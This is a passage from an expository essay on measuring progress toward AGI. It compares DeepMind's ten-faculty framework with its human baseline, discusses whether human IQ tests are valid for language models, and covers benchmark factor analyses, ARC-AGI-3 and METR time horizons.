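where r is the average correlation between the original ten scores and the new ones. Two further measures would record whether a system remembers what it was taught and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts.

Repeating the test would help to identify scores that depend on outside aids. But evaluators need to check the scores themselves as well as the stability of the profile, because the correlation (r) between the two sets of scores would still be 1 if every score fell by half. After a delay, a person may forget how to solve a kind of problem, but a model with fixed parameters should reason as well as before, unless it was relying on something in the earlier conversation.

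### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides intelligence into ten parts, but its list is different. It draws more broadly on psychology and neuroscience, including brain imaging and studies of patients, instead of relying on factor analysis of test scores. Eight of its faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

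Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties is quite different from Hendrycks and colleagues' ten components, although both come from the study of humans. It includes attention and metacognition, which are not among the ten components, but not mathematics or reading, which make up 20% of Hendrycks and colleagues' total. It also leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues still want developers to measure it.

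Burnell and colleagues do not claim that their list is a definitive account of cognition. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and expect machines to have some that people lack. They also consider only what a system can do, not how it does it, and cite David Marr's distinction between the two. A system could therefore get the top score on every scale without using the same algorithms as people.

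The paper's most useful addition is a human baseline. It argues that earlier proposals lack robust comparisons with people, and proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary (high school) education. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms, and the scores are presented as a profile instead of being combined into a total.

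This baseline is lower than Hendrycks and colleagues' highly proficient adult, but beating the median person on every faculty would still be hard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but it must be well below half. Such a system would therefore be more consistently able than most of the people it was compared with. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on everything could match almost anyone in the sample, but that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

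The framework came without scores for any real system, because many of the tests did not exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to create these tests, with $200,000 in prizes. The contest covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the winners on 1 June.

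The framework tests a whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how its parts fit together and customers use the system as a whole. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

### Whether human tests are valid for machines

A short test can reveal a great deal about a person because human abilities are correlated. Someone with an excellent vocabulary will probably do better than average on picture puzzles too, so a vocabulary score helps predict a puzzle score. The same inference may fail for a machine. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. A test can have construct validity for people but not for models.

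*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults. The models mostly scored at or above the 98th percentile of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but five of the six scored below the first percentile on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures.

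The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 145 on verbal comprehension and 81 on perceptual reasoning. If those two scores correlate at about 0.6 among people, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

15 × √[2 × (1 − 0.6)] = 13.4.

The gap of 64 points is nearly five times that. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one person in a million would have a gap that large in the same direction. This was the smallest of the six gaps. Predicting a model's perceptual reasoning from its vocabulary, which is reasonable for a person, would have given a badly wrong result.

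The models' high scores on working memory are hard to compare with people's. When an examiner reads out a list of digits, a person has to hold them in mind, and few people can do this for more than about nine. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues needed lists of up to 1,600 items to tell models apart. Such lists may measure how accurately a model handles long inputs, which is different from the limited memory capacity that the test measures in people.

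Picture puzzles raise the opposite problem, since a model's score can partly reflect how well it makes out the shapes. The puzzles are a good test of reasoning in people because nearly everyone who takes them can see the shapes, so scores differ according to how well people work out the rule. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on one such test when given the puzzles as written descriptions. An engineer also found that enlarging the puzzles in ARC-AGI, an earlier version of ARC-AGI-2, made models do much worse, although the logic was unchanged and people would barely notice the difference.

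Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found the same difference in a more controlled way. They created 39 written algebra problems about balancing shapes on scales and a matching set of 39 that used pictures. Across six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, scores on the written problems rose quickly towards full marks, while scores on the picture version rose much more slowly. Scores improved least on finding the missing part of an image.

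The researchers suspect that the models' design limits how well they can organise what they see, but a simpler possible explanation is too little visual training. Across all nine tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than 50 times the odds of a correct answer that 1.5 Flash had. If the older model got a question right 20% of the time, the newer one would get it right about 93% of the time or more. Because models improved that much in about two years, the weaknesses of one generation are a poor guide to what later models will be unable to do.

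Krakauer tested whether abilities vary together in models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. An earlier analysis of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a single factor accounted for about 66%.

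The correlations between models' benchmark scores do not show that models have a stronger general intelligence than people. Krakauer notes that models improve at nearly everything from one year to the next, which inflates the correlations. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. Models also share much of their training data, and their developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. None of the five benchmarks tested vision or long-term memory, where models depart most clearly from the human pattern.

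Krakauer also compared models released around the same time, using four benchmarks. One factor explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason before answering appeared. That might mean that abilities are becoming less correlated as developers specialise, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, which is far too few to establish a trend.

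Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial defence, because they test each narrow ability separately instead of inferring one from another. Their tests would therefore still work if abilities in machines were unrelated. This method exposed GPT-5's lack of long-term memory, which a conventional exam would have missed. They also advise rewording questions and treat success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient.

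This answers the objection about correlations, but not the one about what each test measures. Testing working memory separately does not help if a model can pass the test by copying its input. Burnell and colleagues list construct validity among the main sources of uncertainty in their framework, and recommend testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats. If a model scores well on a verbal reasoning test and badly on a visual one, the difference at least shows that one of the tests measures something besides reasoning.

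How serious the problem is depends on how people use the score. In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell distinguished tests that are samples of the work from tests that are signs of a hidden trait. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks is to read a warranty and find how long it lasts. This is a sample of something people want done, so a model that can do it reliably is useful regardless of how it works internally. Repeating digits has almost no value in itself. Psychologists use it as a sign of a memory capacity that matters for other tasks, and the evidence for that link comes entirely from people.

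### Yardsticks that need no theory of the mind

Some tests avoid the problem by using people's performance directly, without first sorting it into abilities. One kind gives machines problems that people find easy. People solve the ARC-AGI puzzles easily, but the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set, as Aguilera Briones notes.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a person or model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions and counts the actions needed to complete each level. This measures how much experience a player needs as well as whether it succeeds, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median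 person on 96% of levels. The second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison, because people also remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs for a task. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve of the form

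P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ],

where t is the time the task takes a person and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and k is 0.9, the model would complete about 78% of tasks that take a person a quarter as long, and 22% of those that take four times as long.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are easier to interpret than a percentage of AGI, because an employer knows what 27 hours of a programmer's work is worth. They also have no upper limit, whereas GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 leaves later models almost no room to score higher.

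None of these measures can show what it leaves out. A list of abilities at least prompts researchers to test memory or hearing when no existing benchmark does, as Google's contest did for attention and social cognition. METR's horizon applies only to work like the tasks in its set, and a model that can complete programming tasks that take a person 27 hours may still be unable to follow a film. The time a person needs for a task is also an uncertain guide to how hard it is for a machine. A bookkeeper might take 27 hours to add up a large firm's receipts by hand, while a spreadsheet does it at once. The measure therefore works only if the tasks are long because they require many different decisions.
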